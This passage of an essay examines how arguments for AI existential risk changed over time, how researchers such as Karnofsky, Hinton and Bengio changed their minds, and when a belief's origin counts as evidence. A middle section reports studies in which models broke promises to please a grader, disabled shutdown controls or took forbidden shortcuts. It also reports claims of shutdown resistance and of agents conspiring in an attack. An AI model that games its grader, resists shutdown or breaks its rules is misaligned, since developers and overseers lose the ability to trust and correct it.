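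Some defenders thought Garfinkel had criticised the wrong arguments. *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that several of them do not appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. That may be true of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, but Garfinkel was also describing what readers had taken from their work.

### Three explanations

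Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had been part of these discussions since the early days, thought Ngo's warning was unfair to the founders. In the comments under *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, Dai wrote that many of the "new" arguments were old ones that nobody had written up clearly. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* already dealt with the danger of giving any human too much power. Dai and others had wanted a single AI in charge partly because they feared competition among many AIs would end badly. Ngo apologised and reworded the warning to refer to the conclusions of a field instead of "your conclusions".

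Ngo then suggested three explanations for the changes, and doubted that any one of them accounted for everything:

- Newcomers joined because of the old arguments, then disagreed with them and developed their own.
- The original advocates changed their minds.
- The original advocates changed only their emphasis, or readers had misunderstood them.

If the original advocates had dropped an argument, replaced it and stayed just as confident, that would be good evidence that they started from the conclusion. If newcomers replaced it, the change could have happened without anyone rationalising, though the old argument would still look weaker because people who had taken it seriously came to reject it. A change of emphasis would be very weak evidence of conclusion-first reasoning, unless the advocates began to stress one reason just as evidence undermined another.

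The field's arguments first appeared at different times. The worry about training is mostly a change of emphasis. Yudkowsky illustrated it in 2006 with the possibly apocryphal story of the camouflaged tanks. Researchers later found a real example, a network trained to detect pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray. But part of this worry was new in 2019. Garfinkel said that work by MIRI researchers on networks that develop goals of their own during training went beyond anything in *Superintelligence* or Yudkowsky's essays.

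The change of emphasis was also convenient, because one of the earlier arguments had weakened. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, collected passages in which people at MIRI described two difficulties, specifying what humans value and getting an AI to care about it. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called it a fairly realistic depiction of AI. Barnett argued that MIRI should admit that GPT-4 had made the first difficulty look smaller, instead of treating the second as all it had ever meant. But MIRI had clearly stated the second difficulty too, for example in its 2017 technical agenda, so it didn't invent that difficulty as a replacement.

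The idea of gradually losing control to machines is older than the argument about a sudden jump. In 1863 Butler imagined machines slowly displacing people, and Moravec later described how competition between robot industries could do it. Yudkowsky did not rely on this idea, and in 2006 he treated a gradual transition as the easier case. Dai's fear of competition may have been common in the early circle, but the evidence for that is a recollection. Gradual change became a central reason for alarm mainly through Christiano and other later arrivals. Hanson, who had rejected the sudden jump for years, was not persuaded by this argument either. He objected that economists who study how people hire agents to act for them have not found that cleverer agents are more dangerous to their employers.

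The worry about misuse moved from nanotechnology to AI. In 1998, Yudkowsky feared that people would fight wars with nanotechnology, and he wanted superintelligence to arrive first and prevent them. Researchers who now fear that people will use AI to make weapons have much the same concern about what people will do with powerful technology, but they see AI as part of the danger.

Participants' memories also suggest that newcomers were the largest factor. In his online question-and-answer session, Garfinkel said he felt that "something went wrong, epistemically", though he wasn't sure what. A colleague replied that most people who had held considered views in 2017 still held them, and that younger researchers had changed the average. The colleague first attributed the newcomers' views to their training in machine learning. But one of the newcomers replied that he and others had come from different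 fields, and had chosen machine learning because they already disagreed with MIRI. He also said he remembered events more as Garfinkel did than as the colleague did.

Ngo later decided that he had overstated the variety. In a note added to his post, he wrote that several of the six arguments were facets of one, which he called the "second species" argument. According to this argument, humans control the world because of their intelligence, so machines that are much more intelligent will probably end up in control unless people find a reliable way to prevent it. Turing had said nearly the same in 1951.

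### How far confidence should fall

Ngo thought it would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety if dissenting newcomers arrived or founders changed their minds. Dai answered that any field would see some of both, even an important one, so they should lower confidence only if they were more common than one would expect in an important field. Dai didn't think they were more common than that in AI safety.

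Ngo replied that he had found more changes than he had previously believed there were. He had therefore downgraded the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good", which made him slightly less confident. Dai accepted this once it was clear that Ngo meant he had been surprised by the number of changes.

A likelihood ratio shows how both could be right. Suppose that changes on this scale have a 50 per cent chance if the concern is sound and a 70 per cent chance if it isn't. The ratio is 5 to 7, and someone who was 50 per cent confident in the concern should become about 42 per cent confident. If the changes are equally likely either way, as Dai believed, the ratio is 1 and nobody should change their confidence. Neither of them had a way to measure these chances. Sciences whose conclusions turned out to be right have also revised their reasons, so the ratio is probably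 close to 1 for the field as a whole. It could be much further from 1 for a particular person who changed reasons without losing any confidence.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested why the intelligence explosion had become less prominent. When AI could do very little, it was hard to see how anyone could build a dangerous machine directly, so the argument relied on a machine gaining most of its ability by improving itself. On this account, once researchers were producing impressive systems by ordinary methods, the argument no longer depended on that premise, although the new evidence did not refute it.

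The old and new arguments now coexist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the strong claim and lists loss of control, misuse, war between great powers and permanent authoritarian rule among the causes. *The Problem* still includes Good's intelligence explosion. According to *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book noticed that it still assumes a discontinuity of some kind, because it holds that lessons from weaker AIs won't carry over to a superintelligence. The discontinuity is that safety methods stop working, which could happen even if abilities grow smoothly.

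At the other extreme, Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) offers an "ultra-minimal" case that when the stakes are this high, uncertainty is reason enough for caution and research. Bostrom had reasoned similarly in 2002. This argument can hold even if nearly all the others fail, but only because it supports so little, and it can't justify the strong claim.

### Thorstad on instrumental convergence

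Most versions of the argument, old and new, still use instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that its defenders have not established it in a strong enough form. He separates three claims:

1. Power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. They would probably pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

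The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but writers often argue only for the first. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

Thorstad also examines a mathematical result that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. Its basic idea is that an agent has many possible futures if it keeps running but only one if it shuts down. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down or settle permanently in any of nine other states, and it cares only about where it ends up. If someone assigned different values to the ten states at random, shutting down would be best only one time in ten. In this sense, staying on is better under most sets of goals.

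In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. There the agent only counts sheep, and it can never leave. If Dreamland has 91 states and nine others remain, the same reasoning makes Dreamland the best choice 91 times in 100. Either people can remove the danger by offering AIs a Dreamland, or counting possible goals is a poor way to predict what an AI will do. Thorstad favours the second answer. He says he would help an old lady across the street and not rob her. Someone could shuffle his values to favour robbery, but that doesn't mean he might easily have become a robber. This is close to Garfinkel's point about aeroplane windows, applied to a formal theorem.

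The criticism succeeds against anyone who tries to derive catastrophe from instrumental convergence alone. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both allowed for exceptions. In their view, the third claim also depended on the AI having the wrong values, so the dispute is about whether training will produce good enough values.

Thorstad's evidence is weaker here. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand such instructions better than the machines in the old thought experiments, but much weaker evidence of how a model will act when it expects a reward for doing something else.

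### What experiments on trained models add

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to that. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever scored well. The model may learn to do what the developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. The two behaviors usually look the same because the grader usually rewards what the developers want.

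To separate them, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on thousands of invented documents. These taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and taught the other the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. For an earlier version, the copy taught that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 40 per cent of the time, and the copy taught that it rewards honesty did so 24 per cent of the time. For the version from late in the run, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

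The late version often followed the grader even when its written reasoning included the fact that this conflicted with what its developers wanted. The researchers found a similar trend with trivial coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, the preferences changed much less during training. But these were unfinished models, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others.

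A second experiment, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), tested instrumental convergence more directly by giving ten models seven realistic office tasks, such as preserving a training run that was about to be terminated. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling the shutdown controls, and most versions of the task prohibited the shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts (5.1 per cent), and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of those cases. Blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect.

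Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, attributes earlier reports of models resisting shutdown to instrumental convergence, and notes that the theory is much older than language models. But the theory may not explain every case. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that follow-up work traced much of the resistance in one well-known experiment to ambiguous instructions. Their own results fit the theory better, since models took the shortcut more often when they needed it. The results also fit Thorstad's distinction, because the models usually gave up the task rather than break the rules.

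Both experiments support parts of the original reasoning that did not depend on a sudden jump. On these tasks the late version of o3 behaved somewhat like the AI with a reward button that Yudkowsky imagined in 2004. He published the example long before anyone could test it on a language model, so it isn't a replacement invented to save the conclusion. But a model that breaks a promise to finish some code is very weak evidence that a more powerful one would cause the catastrophe he described. Reward-seeking also wouldn't surprise someone who expects developers to find and fix such faults. Højmark and colleagues predict that the tendency will become stronger as companies do more reinforcement learning, and that ordinary safety training may not remove it. Researchers can test both predictions on later models.

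## People who changed sides later: Karnofsky, Hinton, Bengio and those who left

Holden Karnofsky, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to worry about AI only after publishing objections to the argument or ignoring it for years. They were not early advocates, so their histories can't show how the early advocates reasoned. But all three left statements from before and after they changed their minds, which readers can compare with the reasons they later gave.

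### Karnofsky's objections

Karnofsky first heard about Yudkowsky's views in 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He later recalled accepting at once that AI might become one of the most important developments in history, and that nobody had a particular reason to assume it would be friendly. This is consistent with GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), where he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong choice for donors. In the comments, he complained that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts were. Barnett made a similar complaint about AI doom fifteen years later. So Karnofsky held the weak claim, and something close to the importance claim, well before he changed his mind.

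Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) raised three main objections, one of which was more pessimistic than anything the institute had published about its own plans. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the institute's researchers built a superintelligence with goals they believed to be Friendly and a hundred of the world's best-qualified people checked the proof. He reasoned that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first, and borrowed Wei Dai's comparison with cryptographers, who still find mistakes in their security proofs after decades of practice.

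He also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. Tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given their data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool reports it to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. A tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run this way and expected advanced AI to do the same. Yudkowsky had already argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, but Karnofsky didn't see why, since ordinary software works without them.

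Finally, like Hanson, he doubted that AI would make a sudden jump. He expected specialised programs to change the world so much beforehand that any theory of Friendly AI written in 2012 would probably be useless.

Muehlhauser, who read a draft, agreed that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not clearly answered in writing. Goertzel had found much the same in 2010. Yudkowsky defended the institute's view of tools in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had also described what might change his mind, including clear answers to his objections and public endorsements of the institute's specific arguments from impressive people.

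### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky (2016) announced in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he now took the danger seriously. By then he was running Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, and had made AI a major priority there. He explained his reasons at length in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*.

AI researchers' reactions changed Karnofsky's mind more than any new argument did. In 2012 he had assumed that a subject this important must have experts somewhere, and that they kept quiet because they knew of a strong counterargument. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and had no particular refutation in mind. When he skimmed *Superintelligence* before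 its release, he thought its message was very similar to the institute's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, the book attracted a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, agreed that there was a real problem in aligning a machine's values with people's. After a conference on the subject in early 2015, Karnofsky concluded that there was no hidden counterargument.

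That reasoning is sound. Experts who haven't studied a question will be silent about it whether or not the danger is real, so their silence is hardly evidence of safety. But this removed a reason for doubt without adding a reason for belief, so Karnofsky was left with much the same arguments he had found incomplete in 2012. He also lost confidence in his idea about tools partly because no AI researcher had used it against Bostrom. By his own account, most of those researchers had barely thought about the subject, so their failure to mention the idea is hardly evidence against it.

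Progress in AI gave Karnofsky a better reason to change his mind. He learned more about reinforcement learning, which seemed to make it easier to build a good agent than a good tool. He also learned how hard it is to see why a deep neural network produces a particular answer, whereas the tools he had envisioned were supposed to show users their reasoning. He had recognised both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely.

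People Karnofsky came to trust also influenced him. At first he thought that the people who later formed the effective altruism movement had achieved little and relied on thin arguments. After getting to know them, he was particularly impressed by Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the institute's 2010 paper, and became more inclined to assume that the community had thought its arguments through. He shared a house with one member, Nick Beckstead, but judged that his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part. His trust in the community is hard to separate from his assessment of its arguments, because he trusted it more for having been right, in his view, about AI, and took its case about AI more seriously because he trusted it. He may therefore have counted some of the same evidence twice.

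Karnofsky's views on the danger changed less than his reputation as a convert suggests. In 2012 he already thought that an untested, all-powerful agent would almost certainly be disastrous, and he later mainly revised his estimate of how likely people were to build agents. In July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that if people stayed reckless, the odds of things going well were about 50-50, which is borderline for the strong claim. He still expected a stage when AIs would be about as capable as people, and when even a few months of their labour could provide millions of person-years of safety research.

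By 2025 Karnofsky worked at Anthropic and had a large financial stake in it through his wife, its president and co-founder. That stake might bias his estimate in either direction, since an AI company benefits if people think AI is powerful and also if they think someone can make it safe. The 2016 account is better evidence because he had publicly advised donors against supporting the institute and had to admit that he had misjudged the problem it was working on.

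### Hinton's shorter timetable

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Hinton had not published a list of objections to abandon, but Khatchadourian's 2015 profile of Bostrom describes a conversation between the two men about the risks. Hinton said he expected such AI no sooner than 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton admitted that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He added that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, except that a baby can control its mother. So he continued his work even though he already accepted at least the weak claim.

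Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that all three winners of the 2018 Turing Award (Hinton, Yann LeCun and himself) had revised their estimates of when AI would match the breadth of human ability, previously thought to be decades or even centuries away (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). Hinton left Google in May 2023, mainly so that he could criticise it freely, according to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). He also argued in a talk that digital minds have a built-in advantage over biological ones because computers can pass on what they have learned much faster than people can. Bengio illustrated the point by noting that human speech carries only about 39 bits a second (*Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*).

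Hinton's estimates have stayed well below 50 per cent. In December 2024 he put the risk that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. In September 2026 he agreed that 10 per cent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026)). The later estimate is still the weak claim, but over ten years instead of thirty.

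A month later he sounded closer to the strong claim. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026), he said that people must build AIs that care about them, as a mother cares for her child, or humanity would be "toast". This is consistent with his lower estimates if he thinks that developers will probably succeed, or that machines may not become so powerful. In November he said that he didn't consider himself a doomer, but that humanity might have been better off without AI.

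### Bengio's resistance

Bengio had said much more than Hinton about why he wasn't worried. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, Knight (2016) asked him whether AI might improve itself until nobody could control it. Bengio replied that machines learned slowly and painstakingly from millions of examples, and were "still so stupid". He was more concerned about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs. He also said that a machine would show real understanding of language if it could read a paragraph and sensibly answer any question about it, and that machines were still far from doing so.

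In 2019 Bengio read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He later wrote that he had understood its argument about losing control of AI but continued "somehow looking the other way", since human-level AI seemed so distant. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two he was impressed, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning. He had argued in papers that such reasoning would require ingredients that neural networks lacked, yet he thought OpenAI had probably just added computing power and data. He cut his estimate for human-level AI from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. He began reading more about AI safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

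Bengio's change of mind is the best documented of the three. In 2016 he described what machines could not do, and he changed his forecast when they came close to doing it. A program's ability to answer questions about a paragraph is evidence of how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it doesn't show whether that AI will turn against people. On that question he relied mostly on other people's arguments, some of which he had known since at least 2019.

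Bengio did not welcome the conclusion. In June 2023, he wrote in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Two months later, he described how painful it was to think that his life's work might be destructive, and how people in that position look for comfort in reassuring arguments. He thought about his grandchild, who was 20 months old. He thought biases were probably still affecting his judgement.

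Bengio put it more harshly in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He said he had fallen into "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. This is close to the charge critics make against AI-risk advocates, except that Bengio applied it to his own earlier optimism. The admission is embarrassing and fits what he wrote in 2023. But he made it in an open letter urging researchers to quit the leading AI companies, and a story about overcoming self-deception suited that purpose. It is also a little unfair to his younger self, since his reasons in 2016 accurately described the machines of the time.

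Since then Bengio has become more hopeful about a solution and more worried about how much time is left. According to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), he had felt desperate three years earlier, but his research at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in 2025, convinced him that people can build AI without hidden goals. His proposed "Scientist AI" would make honest predictions about the world and have no goals of its own, which makes it very similar to Karnofsky's tool. Karnofsky had expected developers to build tools by default, but Bengio sees most leading companies building agents and wants to show there is an alternative.

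In November 2026, Yoshua Bengio said in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* that he now expected things to go wrong sooner. One reason was an incident that summer. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton* reports that AI agents developed by OpenAI conspired to attack the website Hugging Face. Bengio also has an interest to declare, because Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to the work of his organization, LawZero, but he didn't have that interest when he changed his mind in 2023.

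### People who moved the other way

Garfinkel cut his estimate of the chance of an existential accident tenfold. Whatever his original estimate was, the new one could be at most 10 per cent, so he could no longer have held the strong claim. This was an awkward conclusion to reach while working at an institute that Bostrom had founded to study such dangers. Garfinkel reached it by looking harder at reasoning he had once accepted, and he needed no new evidence about AI to do so.

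Another early reader of *Superintelligence* thought for about a decade that unaligned superintelligence was obviously the greatest threat to humanity, then publicly rejected the whole case. The physicist David Deutsch had persuaded this reader that people are "universal explainers", able to invent ideas that no amount of data contains. On this view, language models only recombine their training data, and making them larger won't change that. The reader also argued that long-range forecasts of AI are impossible in principle, because anyone who could predict a discovery in detail would already have made it. A machine that could explain things as people do would, on this view, be a person, and its better understanding would make it more moral than humans are.

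These reasons are weaker than Garfinkel's. The claim about language models resembles what Bengio believed about reasoning until GPT-4, and it has become harder to defend as models have improved. The point about discoveries counts against any confident forecast, including one that AI will remain a harmless tool. The moral argument is essentially the one Yudkowsky made in 1996, and it has the same gap, because a mind can know what is right without wanting to do it.

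The same person also recalls absorbing the belief from the surrounding community with little examination, and finding ordinary progress boring compared with doom. This gives critics some support, since it is fairly close to conclusion-first reasoning. But this person adopted the view from a finished book rather than helping to work it out, and former believers have their own reasons for describing an old belief as thoughtless.

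### How much the converts count

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru has questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI to warning about it. It is reasonable to ask what they gain, and Hinton and Bengio did become better known to the public. But both were already at the top of their field, and their new belief implied that their best work might have helped to cause a disaster. People are less likely to go looking for a conclusion like that. The same reasoning counts in Garfinkel's favour.

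The converts learned from one another, so together they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent converts would be. Karnofsky had been discussing Yudkowsky's ideas with the institute's supporters since 2007, and was swayed by the reception of Bostrom's book and by Russell's agreement with part of it. Bengio read Russell and relied on Hinton's argument about digital minds. Hinton had talked to Bostrom in 2015, and his alarm in November 2026 came partly from Christiano. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) reports that Hinton attended Christiano's lectures in Toronto, was terrified to hear that AI might take control within 18 months, and planned to pass the message on to government leaders. If a politician then heard the warning from both men, it should be counted as a single forecast.

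The strength of this evidence depends on whether the conversions were independent. Suppose each is twice as likely if the danger is serious as if it isn't. Three independent conversions would then have a combined likelihood ratio of 8, enough to raise a 10 per cent belief in the danger to about 47 per cent. If two of the three people were simply following the third, the ratio would be 2 and the belief would rise only to about 18 per cent. The right figure is presumably somewhere in between, because Hinton and Bengio did not just take other people's word for it. They saw the same chatbots as everyone else, but were unusually well qualified to judge how surprising they were.

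LeCun was as well qualified as Hinton and Bengio. Bengio testified that LeCun had also revised his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive, yet LeCun told the BBC in 2023 that the idea of AI taking over the world was "a projection of human nature on machines" (Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*). LeCun worked for Meta, which had a commercial interest in reassuring people, but Hinton had worked for Google for years. Expecting powerful AI soon was therefore not enough to make an expert fear it. None of the three had experience of building such a machine to draw on when judging whether it would turn against people.

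People who gave up the belief are evidence too, and if leaving is as informative as joining, each of them cancels one person who adopted it. Karnofsky, Garfinkel and Deutsch's reader all knew *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky became more worried after it appeared, while the other two eventually became less worried. Intelligent people can evidently study the same arguments carefully and reach opposite conclusions.

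## What the origin of a belief can show about its truth

Suppose someone found a diary proving that an early advocate had decided AI would kill everyone before thinking of any reason to expect it. The diary wouldn't settle whether AI will kill everyone, because its contents have no effect on how future machines will behave.

The genetic fallacy is inferring that a belief is true or false merely from its origin. In the stock example, the German chemist August Kekulé dreamt of a snake eating its own tail and guessed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Experiments later confirmed the guess. Rejecting the ring because it came from a dream would confuse how Kekulé found the idea with how chemists justified it.

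### Finding an idea and justifying it

In the 1930s the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, how someone arrives at a belief, from the context of justification, how the belief is supported. According to Srinivasan's *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, he seems to have done so to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. The tobacco industry later made a similar mistake when it argued against smoking bans on the grounds that German scientists of the Nazi period were among the first to show that smoking causes cancer, according to the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (2021).

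Boudry thinks origins are irrelevant only when there is solid independent evidence, as there is about smoking. Suppose a friend claims the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he has persecutory delusions. The CIA could still be listening, but you no longer have much reason to think so.

Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that an unreliable origin is not enough to show that a belief is probably false. Some ways of forming beliefs are reliable, such as looking at a nearby object in daylight, so tracing a belief to one of them supports it. Wishful thinking is unreliable, and so is a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, but the eight-ball is still right half the time. A belief's origin makes it probably false only if the source is "anti-reliable", meaning that it is wrong more often than right. Klement thinks such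 sources are rare, though he suggests teenagers determined to disagree with their parents about everything as a possible example.

McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, illustrates the difference with a car whose fuel gauge reads full. If you learn someone has cut the wire to the tank, you should stop relying on the gauge, but you have no reason to think the tank is empty. If you learn instead that the factory installed the float wrongly, so that the gauge reads full when the tank is empty, you should conclude the tank is probably empty.

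Most accusations against early AI-risk advocates, if true, show only that their belief had no connection with the facts about AI. If someone came to expect catastrophe because they wanted to matter, for example, other people should give that belief no weight and return to whatever they would have thought if that person had never spoken, which may or may not be that AI is safe. To show that AI is safe, a critic would need evidence that beliefs formed this way tend to be false. The best candidate is the long record of people who wrongly predicted the end of the world. That record is a good reason to start out sceptical of such predictions, but it is less informative about extinction than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true.

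Some causes of a belief are also reasons for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. Similarly, Vinge's book changed Yudkowsky's life partly by giving him an argument. A critic who calls Yudkowsky's belief a product of science fiction still has to explain what was wrong with that argument.

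### When a belief's history is fair evidence

A belief's history matters directly when someone offers the fact that people hold it as evidence that it is true. Klement gives the example of being sure that the 2004 Olympics would be in Athens without remembering where he had learned it. He seldom forms such beliefs at random, so the best explanation was that he had learned it from a reliable source, and he could trust it. People reason similarly when they infer that the concern about extinction must have some merit because hundreds of researchers and company heads signed the 2023 statement. A critic may fairly reply that many of the signatories learned the idea from one another, or that some of their companies gain when AI sounds powerful. If the critic is right, the signatures are weaker evidence, but any arguments the signatories can give are no weaker.

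It is much less damaging to point out that someone would have believed something else if they had read different books. Srinivasan (2015) notes in *The Archimedean Urge* that she believes Paris is the capital of France only because someone taught her so, and that this gives her no reason to doubt it. The general objection is at least 2,500 years old. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses could paint, they would paint gods that looked like horses. Srinivasan agrees that this feels damaging to Greek religion, but points out that the gods could still happen to resemble people. LeCun's remark that fear of an AI takeover projects human nature onto machines has the same form and weakness. He may be right about why people find the idea natural, but machines could still seek power for reasons unrelated to human nature.

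She also sees a danger for the critic. Suppose beliefs don't count as knowledge if a different education would have produced different ones. That rule casts doubt on itself, because people are much more likely to accept the philosophical principle behind it if they trained recently at Oxford. Similarly, a critic who dismisses fear of AI as a product of the Extropians list has a background that shaped their scepticism too. Anyone who keeps a belief after noticing how easily they might have held the opposite one has to suppose that they were lucky in their background. Srinivasan thinks this is sometimes true. People who have read Darwin, for example, are luckier than William Paley, who argued that living things must have had a designer and died before Darwin was born.

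In *Indoctrination Anxiety and the Etiology of Belief*, DiPaolo and Simpson (2016) propose a narrower test. They think that when people say "you only believe that because of how you were raised", they often mean that someone indoctrinated you. Its signs are teachers who discourage doubts, treat belief as loyalty to the group, teach students to trust insiders and distrust outsiders, attach pride to believing and shame to disbelieving, and repeat the doctrine far more often than learning requires. They argue that such teaching is anti-reliable by everyone's standards, meaning that it produces mostly false beliefs, because doctrines conflict. In *The Origin of Belief*, they point out even Catholics who approve of indoctrinating children into Catholicism must think most of the world's other indoctrinated children are learning falsehoods. So anyone who finds they were indoctrinated should become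 less confident in what they were taught.

Some philosophers, including White, think that challenges to a belief based on its origin matter only because they remind people that other intelligent, well-informed people disagree. DiPaolo and Simpson reply that believers usually think they have already allowed for disagreement, whereas asking how they came to believe something may reveal facts they didn't know.

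Their test fits the founders of the AI-risk movement badly. In 1998 most of the people around Yudkowsky and Bostrom were looking forward to superintelligence, and they attacked one another's views in public. The test fits some later believers better, such as the reader of *Superintelligence* who recalled absorbing the fear from a community without examining it much. DiPaolo and Simpson would probably call this a partial case, as they do the case of a graduate student surrounded by like-minded scholars. Such a believer need not give up the belief at once. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, argues that a worrying origin can be a reason to do something about the worry even when it doesn't justify abandoning the belief. A sensible first step would be to read the best critics.

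### Yudkowsky's advice applied to Yudkowsky

In *The Genetic Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argued that strong evidence for a belief matters more than its origin. Chemists have tested the structure of benzene so thoroughly that it wouldn't matter if Kekulé had got the idea from a fraudulent spiritualist. But where the evidence is less clear, he thought people should consider where their ideas came from, and should especially suspect ideas they have kept from a source they no longer trust. His example was people who stop believing that God wrote the Bible but still think it contains indispensable ethical wisdom. He didn't want them to reverse everything in it, since a bad source is no guide to the truth in either direction. Hal Finney, a member of the Extropians list, suggested calling the legitimate use of origins "the genetic heuristic".

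Yudkowsky wrote this in 2008, the same year he described his own change of mind. By then he had rejected much of what he believed as a teenager, but he still held the importance claim and still expected that an AI would improve itself very suddenly. By his own advice, he should have been especially suspicious of these two beliefs. That doesn't make them false, and he had given up enough of his other early beliefs to show that he wasn't trying to preserve them all.

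### Five considerations out of twenty

An invented example shows how much the selection of arguments can matter. Suppose many separate considerations bear on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and each points either towards catastrophe or away from it. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing towards catastrophe if the strong claim is true, and a 40 per cent chance if it is false. A single consideration that points towards catastrophe therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

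An honest inquirer picks five considerations at random, and all five point towards catastrophe. If they are independent, their likelihood ratios of 1.5 each multiply to about 7.6. Someone who initially gave the strong claim a 10 per cent probability should now give it about 46 per cent.

Now suppose that an advocate who has already settled on catastrophe goes through twenty considerations and reports five that support it. The advocate's readers may hear the same five as the inquirer's, and each may be perfectly true. But if all they learn is that at least five of the twenty point towards catastrophe, they should ask how likely that was in either case. With probability *p* for each consideration, the chance of finding at least five is the sum, for *k* from 5 to 20, of

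C(20, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* considerations from twenty. When *p* is 0.6, the chance is about 99.97 per cent. When *p* is 0.4, it is about 95 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.05, which raises a 10 per cent belief to about 10.5 per cent. The advocate would almost certainly have found five favourable considerations even if the strong claim were false.

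The ratio depends heavily on how many considerations the advocate looked at and how many were favourable. If the advocate had looked at only ten, learning that at least five were favourable would give a ratio of about 2.3. If at least fifteen of the twenty were favourable, the ratio would be about 78, because an advocate would very rarely find that many if the claim were false. Selectively reported evidence can therefore still be informative, but readers can't tell how informative it is unless they know how the advocate chose it.

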